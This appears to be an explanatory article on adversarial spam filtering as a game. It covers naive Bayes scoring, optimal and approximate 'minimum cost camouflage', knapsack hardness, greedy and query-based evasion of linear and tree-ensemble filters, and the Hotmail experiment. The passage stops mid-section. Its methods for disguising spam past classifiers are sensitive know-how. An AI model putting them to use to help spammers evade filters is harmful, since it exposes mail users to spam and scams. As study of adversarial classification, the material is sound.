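# Approximate and suboptimal strategies in adversarial spam filtering

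## How is spam filtering a game, and what would optimal play mean?

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam, meaning unsolicited bulk mail, and legitimate mail. Since the late 1990s, many filters have learned to do this from messages that people have labeled, using a statistical method to find the words and other properties that go with each label. This works as long as new spam resembles old spam, so spammers keep changing their messages. They add innocent words or break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and when filters catch up with one trick, they switch to another.

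Spam filtering is a game in the sense used in game theory because the success of the filter and the spammer each depends on what the other does. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the first formal model of this game, in which each side has costs and gains. They worked out how an optimal spammer would disguise messages and how an optimal filter would respond. They also recognized that the best strategy can take too much computation to find, and that real spammers often fail to play it. Later researchers have looked for alternatives to optimal play.

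### How a learned filter scores a message

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the earliest learned spam filters. In its simplest form, the filter represents each message as a list of yes-or-no properties, called features, such as whether the word "free" or "meeting" occurs in it. The researchers kept the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail, trained the filter on 1,538 labelled messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it labelled as junk were junk.

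Naive Bayes combines the answers. An exact calculation would need the probability of every combination of words, and no collection of mail is large enough to supply that. Naive Bayes instead treats words as independent of one another within spam, and again within legitimate mail, so it only needs counts of how often each word appears in each kind. The assumption is false, since "free" and "offer" tend to appear together. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting probabilities to be very accurate, but the filter still sorted mail well.

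Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all features, of log [P(value | spam) / P(value | legitimate)]

Here P(value | spam) is the share of spam in which the feature has the value found in this message. The total is the message's score. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of spam and 25% of legitimate mail. Its presence contributes ln(0.10/0.25), or about −0.92, and its absence contributes ln(0.90/0.75), or about +0.18. A spammer who inserts the word therefore lowers the score by about 1.10, whatever else the message contains. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) class naive Bayes as a linear classifier, in which every feature has a fixed weight and the filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold.

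The threshold for blocking a message should be higher than a 50% probability of spam, which would be right only if both kinds of error were equally bad. A user can delete a stray advertisement in a second, but may never learn that a legitimate message was lost. In November 2026, a faulty update to Microsoft's spam rules made its servers reject some mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*. The messages bounced back to their senders, so the recipients could not find them in their spam folders.

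Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, quantified the difference. Let λ be how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to pass a spam one. The filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed λ to 1. For a filter that deletes what it blocks, they used λ = 999, which requires 99.9% certainty, the same level that Sahami and colleagues had used. For a filter that returns blocked mail with a request to send it again, they thought λ = 9 reasonable, or even λ = 1 if the recipient doesn't mind the sender's extra work. A higher λ also lets more spam through. On their test collection, Ling-Spam, which mixes 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages, the best configuration for λ = 1 caught 83% of the spam. With the same processing of words and λ = 999, the figure fell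 to 63%.

How far a message's score lies above the threshold is its gap. A spammer has to close the gap to get the message delivered.

Naive Bayes is now a baseline, no longer the best available method. *EvoMail* (2025) reports that it reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for BERT, a neural network that takes a word's context into account. Gmail has added a large language model trained on spam and scams, which blocks 20% more spam than before, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024). SpamAssassin, an open-source filter still in wide use according to *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), still includes a Bayesian classifier. Naive Bayes is useful for the theory because its score is additive, which makes it possible to state exactly what a disguise must achieve.

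### The 2004 model

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues the filter counts as a player, although the choices are really its designer's. Each player receives a utility, a number for how good an outcome is. These are the values from the paper's spam experiments:

| Outcome | Filter's utility | Spammer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
| Filter passes spam | −1 | 20 |
| Filter passes legitimate mail | 1 | 0 |
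| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The filter's utilities determine its threshold for blocking a message. Blocking is better when the odds of spam exceed the utility lost by blocking legitimate mail divided by the utility gained by blocking spam. With the mildest penalty, that ratio is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which requires about 85% certainty. The two harsher penalties raise the requirement to about 98% and 99.8%. The general model also subtracts utility for measuring features, which matters in counter-terrorism, for example, but hardly at all for email.

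Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and the costs add up. They can represent effort or the damage a change does to the sales pitch. The experiments used three versions: adding words at a cost of 1 each, adding text at 0.1 per character, and replacing words with synonyms at 1 each. Delivery was worth 20, so the spammer could add or replace about 20 words, or add about 200 characters, before the cost exceeded the gain.

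The spammer's optimal strategy follows from these numbers. A message that already passes needs no work. For a blocked one, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise, the lowest-cost altered version that the filter passes:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap

The paper calls the cheapest disguise that gets past the filter "minimum cost camouflage". Finding it can be computationally hard, but the decision that follows is simple. The spammer uses the disguise if it costs less than delivery is worth and otherwise leaves the message alone. If delivery is worth 20 and the cheapest disguise costs 12, the spammer uses it and gains 8. If the disguise costs 23, the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it.

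A spammer who plays this way defeats an unprepared filter. On Ling-Spam, with the mildest penalty, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their original form and all 481 once the optimal spammer could add words. The paper's remedy, a filter that accounts for the spammer's disguises, prevented most of these additional misses.

Five assumptions hold the model up:

- Both players know all the relevant parameters, including each other's utilities, the cost of every change and the weights that the filter has learned.
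- The spammer takes the filter to be plain naive Bayes, built without any thought of an adversary.
- The filter's designer takes the spammer to be playing the optimal strategy just described.
- Nobody has tampered with the mail on which the filter trained.
- Changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of some third value.

The first two assumptions are an odd combination, because the spammer knows every weight in the filter but does not suspect that its designer has planned for disguises. In effect, they fix the order of moves. The spammer responds to a naive filter, the designer responds to the spammer, and the main analysis stops there.

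The assumption of shared knowledge has drawn the most criticism. Dalvi and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected each player to be able to roughly guess the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic, because spammers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, found that later game models had mostly kept it. They also explained that a designer who knows the spammer's costs and beliefs can compute how the spammer will disguise each message, so the probability that one given message turns into another is always 0 or 1. Without that knowledge, the designer has to estimate probabilities in between.

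### What "optimal" can mean

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The spammer's best response to plain naive Bayes is to use the disguise that takes the least effort, and only when the gain outweighs that effort. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues derived is meant as a best response to that spammer.

This pair of strategies may not be stable, because a spammer who noticed the new filter might do better with different disguises. A "solution" in game theory usually means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This is a much stronger requirement than one round of best responses.

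In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the filter's designer moves first, which suits a filter that stays in service for months while spammers probe it. The optimal filter is the one that performs best after the spammer's best response, even if another filter would do better on unaltered mail. The opening filter of the 2004 model is not optimal in this sense, because it is chosen without considering the spammer. As Naveiro and colleagues note, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues used the Stackelberg form in 2011, still assuming that each player knows the other's payoffs.

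These notions are all exact, so someone who cannot reach the optimum needs a way to measure how close a substitute comes. For the spammer, Lowd and Meek define the "minimal adversarial cost" as the lowest cost of any disguise that passes the filter, and accept any passing disguise that costs at most k times that minimum. A disguise's approximation factor is its cost divided by the minimum, so a factor of 1 is optimal and a factor of 2 means twice the minimum cost.

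However, a good approximation factor does not guarantee a good profit. In the earlier example, the cheapest disguise costs 12 and delivery is worth 20, so the optimal spammer makes a profit of 8. A spammer who can only find a disguise at twice the minimum cost would pay 24, so it is better for them not to disguise the message and to earn nothing.

### Two different failures of optimality

Dalvi and colleagues list "Approximately optimal strategies" as future work at the end of their paper. Where the optimal strategy would take too much computation to find, they call for approximate solutions and "weaker notions of optimality". They add that real adversaries will often act suboptimally and that "it would be good to take this into account".

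The computational difficulty comes from the number of possible filters. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A filter labels each one as spam or legitimate, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. Three features already allow 256 filters, and five allow more than four billion. An optimal filter exists, but there are too many candidates to search directly. The alternative is a method that needs less computation, preferably with a proof of how far its result can fall short of the optimum. An approximation factor is one form such a guarantee can take.

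A suboptimal spammer is one whose choice is not a best response, whether for lack of knowledge, computation, care or consistency. The designer of a filter has to predict what such a spammer will do. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the perfect answer to a perfect spammer and still build the wrong filter, because the actual spammer does something else. Prediction requires evidence about how spammers behave and a model that can represent that behaviour. Computational difficulty is also one cause of suboptimal play, since a spammer who cannot compute the best disguise will settle for another.

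The 2004 paper is not quite consistent about optimal play. It declines to look for an equilibrium partly because equilibrium strategies assume an optimal opponent, which it calls "highly unrealistic" for this problem, but it then builds its own filter on the assumption that the spammer plays optimally. That assumption would be safe in a game where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because a strategy that guards against the strongest opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. Spam filtering lacks this guarantee because blocking a legitimate message lowers the filter's utility by as much as 1,000 and brings the spammer nothing, so whether the assumption is safe has to be measured.

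### A three-word example

Strategies can be compared using an example small enough to work by hand. Scores are in tenths of a log-odds unit to keep all the numbers whole. A spam message has a gap of 10, so a disguise must lower its score by at least 10. The message contains none of the three words below. The spammer may add any combination of them, each at most once, but can make no other change. Delivery is worth 20, as in the 2004 experiments.

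| Word | Lowers the score by | Costs the spammer | Share of spam containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| C | 9 | 5 | 10% |

Under naive Bayes, these figures are consistent with words that are somewhat more common in legitimate mail than in spam. A and C would each occur in about 21% of legitimate messages, and B in about 12%.

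## How hard is the cheapest disguise to find when the filter is known?

The three words in the example allow eight combinations, few enough for a spammer to check one by one. No single word closes the gap of 10. A and B together lower the score by 11 and cost 6. B and C also lower it by 11 but cost 7. A and C lower it by 18 but cost 9, and all three cost 11, so A and B are the cheapest disguise. A filter with 500 yes-or-no features allows 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 151 digits, so the spammer needs a method that avoids checking most of them.

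### The integer program and the knapsack

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the spammer's search as an integer linear program, a standard form in which the goal and the constraints are sums and the unknowns are whole numbers. Each possible change has its own variable δ(i,v), which is 1 if the spammer changes feature i to value v and 0 if not. Let c(i,v) be the cost of that change and g(i,v) its gain, meaning how far it lowers the score. The program is:

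minimise the sum of c(i,v) · δ(i,v) over all changes

subject to: the sum of g(i,v) · δ(i,v) ≥ gap

and, for each feature i, the sum of δ(i,v) over its values v ≤ 1

The last constraint prevents the spammer from giving a feature two values at once. When a word has several synonyms, the spammer can replace it with only one of them.

Finding the cheapest disguise is a version of the knapsack problem. In the usual version, a hiker packs the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the minimum version, a buyer looks for the cheapest set of items whose sizes add up to at least a required total. Any minimum knapsack problem becomes a spam problem if each item is a word, its size is the gain, its price is the cost and the required total is the gap. A fast method for finding the cheapest disguise would therefore solve every minimum knapsack problem quickly. Minimum knapsack is NP-hard,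 so finding the cheapest disguise is too. A method guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

The two versions of knapsack are equivalent if the answer has to be exact, because choosing which words to use is the same as choosing which to leave out. In the example, the three gains add up to 20 and the spammer needs 10, so the gains of the omitted words can total at most 10. The set with the highest total cost within this limit is C alone, so the spammer uses A and B.

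### What the hardness result implies

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so nearly every real message can still be easy to disguise, and against a linear filter this is roughly true. *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"* (2016) describes both versions of knapsack as only weakly NP-hard. The difficulty depends on numbers with many digits and disappears when they are small whole numbers. A filter's weights may have many decimal places, but a spammer can ignore most of them by aiming to pass the filter by a small margin.

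The result also applies only to finding the exact minimum. To find some disguise that gets past a linear filter, the spammer only has to make every change that lowers the score and see whether the message passes. NP-hardness therefore gives the filter's designer very little protection. Encryption needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, and nobody has shown that typical spam messages produce such problems.

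### The dynamic program

Dalvi and colleagues solved the integer program with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. The inputs are the gap, the list of possible changes with their gains and costs, and a unit for rounding. After rounding, the gap is a whole number of units, W, and so is every gain. Let C(i,w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i features. Then:

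C(i,w) = 0 if w ≤ 0, since nothing remains to be done

C(0,w) = ∞ if w > 0, since no features remain to change

otherwise, C(i,w) = the minimum, over the values v of feature i, of c(i,v) + C(i−1, w − g(i,v))

The values include the feature's current one, which has zero cost and zero gain. The algorithm skips values that would raise the score. For n features, C(n,W) is the cost of the cheapest disguise in the rounded problem, and the stored choices show which changes to make.

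Suppose we measure the three-word example in units of 2, rounding gains down and the gap up. The gains are then 4 units each for A and C and 1 for B, and the gap is 5. The table shows the lowest cost of each reduction as more words become available.

| Words available | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | impossible |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
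| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

For the bottom right entry, the algorithm picks the lower of two costs. The cost is 6 without C and 7 with it, which is 5 for C plus 2 from the row above for the one remaining unit. The algorithm keeps 6, which is the true optimum.

The running time is at most proportional to the rounded gap, W, times the total number of feature values, written O(W · Σ|Xᵢ|). With 500 yes-or-no features and a W of 1,000, that is about a million steps. Halving the rounding unit doubles both W and the work.

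Smaller units improve accuracy because rounding discards less of each gain. Rounding gains down and the gap up ensures that the disguise passes, but the algorithm can miss a cheaper one that passes narrowly. In units of 4, B's gain rounds to zero, A and C gain 2 units each and the gap becomes 3 units, so the algorithm has to choose A and C, at a cost of 9. With units of size u, rounding lowers each change's gain by less than u and raises the gap by less than u. The result therefore never costs more than the cheapest disguise that overshoots the gap by at least (k + 1)u, where k is the number of changes in that disguise. This margin shrinks as u does.

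This limits the error in the score but does not directly give an approximation factor for the cost. To get one, the table can instead store the largest reduction available at each total cost. If the costs are small whole numbers, the answer is exact and the log-odds need no rounding. The 2004 experiments had such costs, and 200 columns would have been enough for them.

If the costs are arbitrary, rounding them leads to an approximation scheme, a method that finds a solution within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε the user chooses. *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"* gives a scheme for minimum knapsack that runs in time proportional to n³/ε, where n is the number of items. The algorithm first quickly finds a solution that costs at most twice the minimum, then uses that cost to determine how coarsely it can round.

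### Faster algorithms from 2026

Several papers from autumn 2026 lowered the worst-case running times for knapsack. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, gave an approximation scheme for the usual, maximising version whose running time grows as (1/ε)^1.981, apart from logarithmic factors and the time to read the input. The previous best exponent was 2, and the first such scheme, from 1975, had an exponent of 4. For an error of 1% (ε = 0.01), the new exponent reduces the main term from 10,000 to about 9,160. Zhou (2026), in *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time*, made a similar improvement for exact solutions, with an exponent of 1.961 on the largest item weight or the largest profit, whichever is smaller.

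An approximation guarantee for the maximising version does not ensure that the spammer's disguise is close to the minimum cost. Suppose the available words cost 1,000 in total and the cheapest disguise costs 6, so the best set to leave out costs 994. A set within 1% of that might cost only 985, leaving the spammer with a disguise that costs 15, or 2.5 times the minimum.

The variant with several possible values per feature is called multiple-choice knapsack. *Simpler Algorithms for Knapsack, Subset Sum, and Min-Plus Convolution* (Vaughn, 2026) gives an algorithm for it that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro developed under Vaughn's direction. For the spammer, its running time depends on the number of features, the number of possible values and the widest range of gains within one feature, but no longer on the gap. This helps when the gap is much larger than any one word can contribute. The practical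 benefit for ordinary spam is small, since even the slowest version of the 2004 attack took only about half a second per message.

### Two ways to prune the search

Dalvi and colleagues also gave two rules that shorten the search without changing its result. One detects messages that are not worth disguising. The spammer finds the change with the largest gain per unit of cost and compares that rate with the gap divided by the value of delivery. If the rate is lower, any disguise that closes the gap costs more than delivery is worth. In the example, A has the best rate, 9/4 = 2.25. If delivery were worth only 4, the required rate would be 10/4 = 2.5, and the spammer could give up without filling in the table. The rule misses some of these messages. With delivery worth 5, the required rate is only 2, so the search goes ahead and finds that the cheapest disguise costs 6, more than delivery is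 worth.

The other rule is useful when many changes have the same cost. If two new values of one feature cost the same, the spammer only needs to consider the one with the larger gain. Among all changes at a given cost, the spammer only needs to keep those with the largest gains, stopping once their combined gain covers the gap. For example, if a word's cost is its length, the spammer can ignore all but the few most effective five-letter words.

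### When greedy choice is enough

If the spammer can only add words and wants to add as few as possible, they can find the best disguise without a table by adding the word with the largest gain, then the next largest, until the message passes. If this takes k words, no k − 1 words would have worked, because the best k − 1 fell short. Dalvi and colleagues used this greedy method in their experiment with added words. It also gives the best attack for a spammer who can change only a fixed number of words and wants the lowest possible score, which is the case *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) treats.

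The argument fails when costs differ. Suppose the spammer instead ranks words by gain per unit of cost, which is 2.25 for A, 1.8 for C and 1 for B. The spammer takes A, which leaves the message 1 point short, and then takes C. The total cost is 9 and the optimal cost is 6, an approximation factor of 1.5. The spammer can't drop either word, but replacing C with B gives the optimal solution.

The effect of this mistake depends on the value of delivery. If delivery is worth 20, the greedy spammer earns 11 instead of 14. If it is worth 8, the exact spammer sends the disguised message and gains 2, while the greedy one finds a disguise costing 9 and gives up.

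Greedy choice by rate exceeds the cost of the cheapest disguise by at most the cost of the last word added. The earlier words achieved their reduction at the best available rates and had not yet closed the gap, so together they cost no more than the cheapest disguise. If no word costs more than 1 and the cheapest disguise costs 15, the greedy result costs at most 16, or about 7% too much. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) likewise states that greedy choice works well when every item's cost is small compared with the optimum. The approximation scheme it describes uses dynamic programming for the high-cost items and greedy choice to add the low-cost ones.

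Without that condition, the loss can be large. Suppose the example also includes a word D that lowers the score by 57 and has a cost of 19. Its rate of 3 is the best of the four words, so the greedy spammer picks it first and stops. This disguise has a cost of 19, while another available disguise has a cost of 6.

A spammer can also check how close a disguise's cost is to the minimum without knowing the minimum. If words could be added in fractions, the cheapest way to close the gap would be to add all of A and one-ninth of C, at a cost of about 4.56. A disguise made of whole words can't cost less than that, so the greedy result of 9 is at most about twice the minimum.

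Extra constraints tighten this bound. Adding A alone leaves the message 1 point short, so the disguise must include B or C. By the same reasoning, it must include A or B, and A or C. These constraints raise the fractional minimum to 5.5, reached by taking half of each word. Since all the costs are whole numbers, this proves that 6 is optimal. *On bounded pitch inequalities for the min-knapsack polytope* (2018) shows that constraints of this kind and a simple rounding procedure always lead to a solution within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

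### Filters that are not linear

These methods depend on each word having a fixed effect on the score. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012), in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, extended approximate search to linear classifiers with more than two classes, but many filters are not linear. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of tests to a message to reach a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees.

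In an ensemble, greedy choice can miss the cheapest disguise even when every word costs the same, because the effect of one word can depend on another. Suppose the gap is 5 and each added word costs 1. One tree lowers the score by 6, but only if "agenda" and "minutes" both occur. Five other words lower the score by 1 each. A greedy spammer sees no gain from adding "agenda" or "minutes" alone, so it adds the other five words at a total cost of 5, although adding "agenda" and "minutes" together would cost only 2.

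*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian et al., 2015) showed how to find the exact optimum with a mixed-integer program, which combines whole-number and continuous variables. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees and another variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 3 is also below 5), select exactly one leaf per tree and require the chosen leaves' total to give the label the attacker wants. Within these constraints, it minimises the distance from the original. The program's size grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but solving it can take a very long time.

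They therefore added a faster approximate method, which repeatedly makes the single change that moves the score furthest until the label flips. To find each change, the algorithm goes through each tree once and abandons any branch that would need more than one change to reach, because trying every possible change separately would be slow with thousands of trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested these methods on images of handwritten digits rather than email. On 100 images, they looked for the smallest change that would fool each of several classifiers trained to tell a 2 from a 6. A standard commercial solver found the exact optimum for ordinary tree ensembles. These ensembles were very easy to fool, despite error rates of 0.25% or less. But for an ensemble trained to resist such attacks, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they started it from the approximate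 solution and took the best result after an hour.

The comparison between classifiers needs some care. The researchers had no exact method for a neural network and one other non-linear classifier, so they used local search, including gradient descent, which follows the direction in which the score changes fastest. Local search can stop where no small step helps, even though a better disguise exists elsewhere. It therefore gives only an upper limit on the minimum cost, and a poor search can make a classifier look harder to evade than it is.

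Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, studied a search that picks features at random and changes each one if doing so improves the spammer's objective, which combines the filter's score with a penalty for altering the message. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. In their experiments, the probability of missing the optimum fell quickly as the number of starts increased. In the worst case, however, the number of starts needed can grow exponentially, so there is no useful general guarantee.

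Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) later noticed, in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, that attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On two datasets, one of them about web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of 10,000 successful attacks. Their methods searched only the commonly changed features first, and ran the full search if that failed or ran out of time. This made the attacks 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster. The paper measured distance by the largest change to any one feature, which is different from a spammer's total effort.

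For some restricted ensembles, the attacker's problem again has the structure of a knapsack problem. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), the attacker maximises the total gain within a limit on the size of the change and chooses at most one attack per tree, much as a spammer chooses one value per feature. For ordinary ensembles, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) judges that exact checks take a lot of computation but are generally possible, unlike those for state-of-the-art neural networks. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) adds that exact search finds the worst case, which heuristic attacks may miss.

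Text filters can be non-linear in other ways. *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (Burago and Lowd, 2015) describes an attack on a filter that judges a message by how well it compresses alongside known spam and legitimate mail, so the effect of a word depends on where it appears. The attackers had a sample of mail similar to the filter's training data, but not the filter itself. From that sample, they learned to generate text that could be appended to any message. The median spam message passed after growing by just 11%.

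Neural filters have also failed against approximate attacks. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), the attack made at most 30 character edits to each message from the Enron spam collection. The classifier misclassified 90% of the altered messages with more than 90% confidence. Both results are old, and neither establishes how close the disguises were to the cheapest possible, but they do show that a spammer can succeed without knowing the cheapest one.

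### When one word can replace another

Whether a disguise is near-optimal depends on the cost function. Many models add a cost for each feature that changes, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik argued that this overstates the cost, because the message still means the same thing. They grouped features into classes of equivalents, such as synonyms or slightly altered spellings like "claerance" for "clearance", and their cost function assigns zero cost to a swap within a class.

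In simulated attacks using Enron email, allowing such substitutions greatly reduced the attacker's cost, and larger classes reduced it further. The 2004 model had already allowed synonyms, but at a cost of 1 per replacement. The right cost depends on how much a substitution harms the sales pitch, and a misspelling may put off more readers than a synonym does.

Changing the cost function can turn an optimal disguise into a poor one. Suppose the message in the three-word example also contains "money", and the spammer can now replace it with "cash" at a cost of 1, which lowers the score by 8. Making this substitution and adding B closes the gap at a total cost of 3. Adding A and B still costs 6, but this is now twice the minimum, so its approximation factor rises from 1 to 2. If delivery is worth 5, the spammer sends the message only if substitution is possible.

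## How near to the cheapest disguise can a spammer get by testing messages?

Most of the searches described so far need the filter's weights. A spammer without them can still send a message to an account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. Each test message is a query with a yes-or-no answer. Lowd and Meek asked how good a disguise a spammer can find with a reasonable number of queries.

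In their model, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The spammer knows what each change costs and may query any combination of features. A class of filters is "k-learnable" under a class of cost functions if a single algorithm finds a disguise with an approximation factor of at most k for every filter and cost function in those classes. The number of queries must also be at most polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. With n features, n² or n³ queries would qualify, but 2ⁿ would not.

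This definition limits only the queries, so the spammer can do any amount of computation between them. It also doesn't require a copy of the filter. One good disguise is enough, even if the spammer never finds out how the filter treats most other messages.

Against some filters, no algorithm can find the best disguise without luck or an exhaustive search. Suppose a filter passes only two messages in the whole space, and the spammer starts with the less useful one. Each failed query then rules out only one candidate. Other filters are very easy to learn. If a filter blocks exactly those messages that contain "free" and lack "meeting", the spammer can change one feature of a blocked message at a time, note which changes get it through, and learn the whole rule in n queries, one for each feature.

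### Linear filters with continuous features

For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can find a disguise that changes the message by at most 1 + ε times the smallest change that would get it through, for any ε above zero. Their algorithm starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. When the label flips, the feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight. The algorithm adjusts that feature until the message lies a known distance from the filter's boundary. It then measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the label, which gives their relative weights, because a feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.

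A spammer with good estimates of the weights can easily find the cheapest disguise, which changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. There is no knapsack problem to solve, because there is no limit on how much one feature can change. If the spammer in the three-word example could add words in any amount, 1.11 units of A would close the gap at a cost of 4.44, and any use of B or C would cost more.

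### Words that are either present or absent

If a feature records only whether a word is in the message, a spammer can add that word only once, and this makes even a basic question hard. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given yes-or-no feature matters at all, that is, whether changing it would change the label of any message. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their solutions are easy to check. Here, two queries are enough to check a proposed message, one with the feature and one without it.

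The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly t. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 9, the matching filter has three words with those weights and a fourth word with a weight of 0.5, and it blocks any message whose score exceeds t. The fourth word can change the label only if the other words in the message add up to exactly t, because every other total is at least 1 away. It therefore matters when t = 13, since 4 + 9 = 13, but not when t = 12, because no combination of the numbers adds up to 12. A fast way to tell which words matter would thus solve every subset sum problem quickly. The difficulty is computational, so knowing all the weights does not remove it.

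A spammer can do without this knowledge. Lowd and Meek showed that, if all changes count equally, a simple search always finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from the message that passes and treats it as a disguise with many changes. The spammer then tries undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with one new one, and checks each attempt with a query. The search stops when no such step produces a message that passes.

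The search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. To see why, suppose that the smallest disguise makes m changes, the current one makes more than 2m, and they have none in common. The m changes together close the gap, so at least one of them lowers the score by gap/m or more. Every change in the current disguise is necessary, so if any one is left out, the rest fall short of the gap. At least 2m changes remain, enough to form m pairs. Together these pairs lower the score by less than the gap, so at least one pair lowers it by less than gap/m. Replacing that pair with the single change identified above gives a message that still passes and has one fewer change, so the search cannot have finished. If the two disguises share some changes, the same argument applies to the changes they don't share.

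The search can stop before it finds the smallest set of words. Suppose the gap is 10, two words each lower the score by 5, and three others each lower it by 4. The three weaker words together lower the score by 12, which is enough to pass the filter. Removing one leaves 8, and replacing two with a stronger word gives 9, so the search ends with three words even though the two stronger ones would be enough. A spammer who knew the weights would find that pair by choosing the strongest words first, so the extra word is due entirely to not knowing them. The proof also requires equal costs, because otherwise one strong word might cost more than the two weak ones it replaces.

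### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the search on two linear filters, a naive Bayes classifier and a maximum entropy model. They trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though the researchers thought inconsistent labelling had inflated this figure.

The simulated spammer did not know the full list of features and chose from one of three lists of English words: 23,000 from a dictionary, the 1,000 most common in the training mail, or 1,000 picked at random. Each word added or obscured counted as one change. For each combination of filter and list, the researchers ran the search 1,000 times, each starting from one spam message and one legitimate message.

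| Filter and word list | Median cost | Median cost relative to optimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
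| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise cost between 10.5% and 16.7% more than the optimum, and the worst cost 50% more, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the search found no single feature that changed the label. At that stage, the spammer could only swap words between the bodies of the two starting messages, and sometimes other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of messages would usually solve the problem. Without a second attempt, the spammer got a near-optimal disguise in about 84% of the naive Bayes runs and 72% of the maximum entropy runs.

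The dictionary is 23 times as long as the other lists, and using it took 10 to 13 times as many queries, but the median disguise for naive Bayes was 8 to 11 words shorter. The approximation factor doesn't reflect this improvement, apparently because the researchers compared each disguise with the best one available from the same list.

Naive Bayes was harder to evade because fewer of its features had large weights, so a disguise needed more words. If delivery were worth 20, as in the 2004 experiments, at least half of the naive Bayes disguises would have cost the spammer more than they earned, even though they were close to optimal.

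### Searching without learning the filter

The algorithm for continuous features estimates every weight before it searches for a disguise. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that a spammer can skip this step and that the filter need not be linear. Their results cover filters for which either the blocked messages or the passed ones form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Both sets are convex for a linear filter, but only the passed set is convex for a filter that blocks every message beyond some distance from typical mail.

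Suppose the set of messages the filter blocks is convex and the cost of a disguise is the sum of the costs of its changes. With two features, the disguises that cost at most C form a diamond around the original message. With D features, the shape has 2D corners, and each corner is a message with one feature raised or lowered as far as C allows. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it also blocks everything inside the shape, so the cheapest disguise must cost more than C. If any corner passes, the spammer has a disguise that costs C. The spammer therefore needs at most 2D queries to find out whether C is too low.

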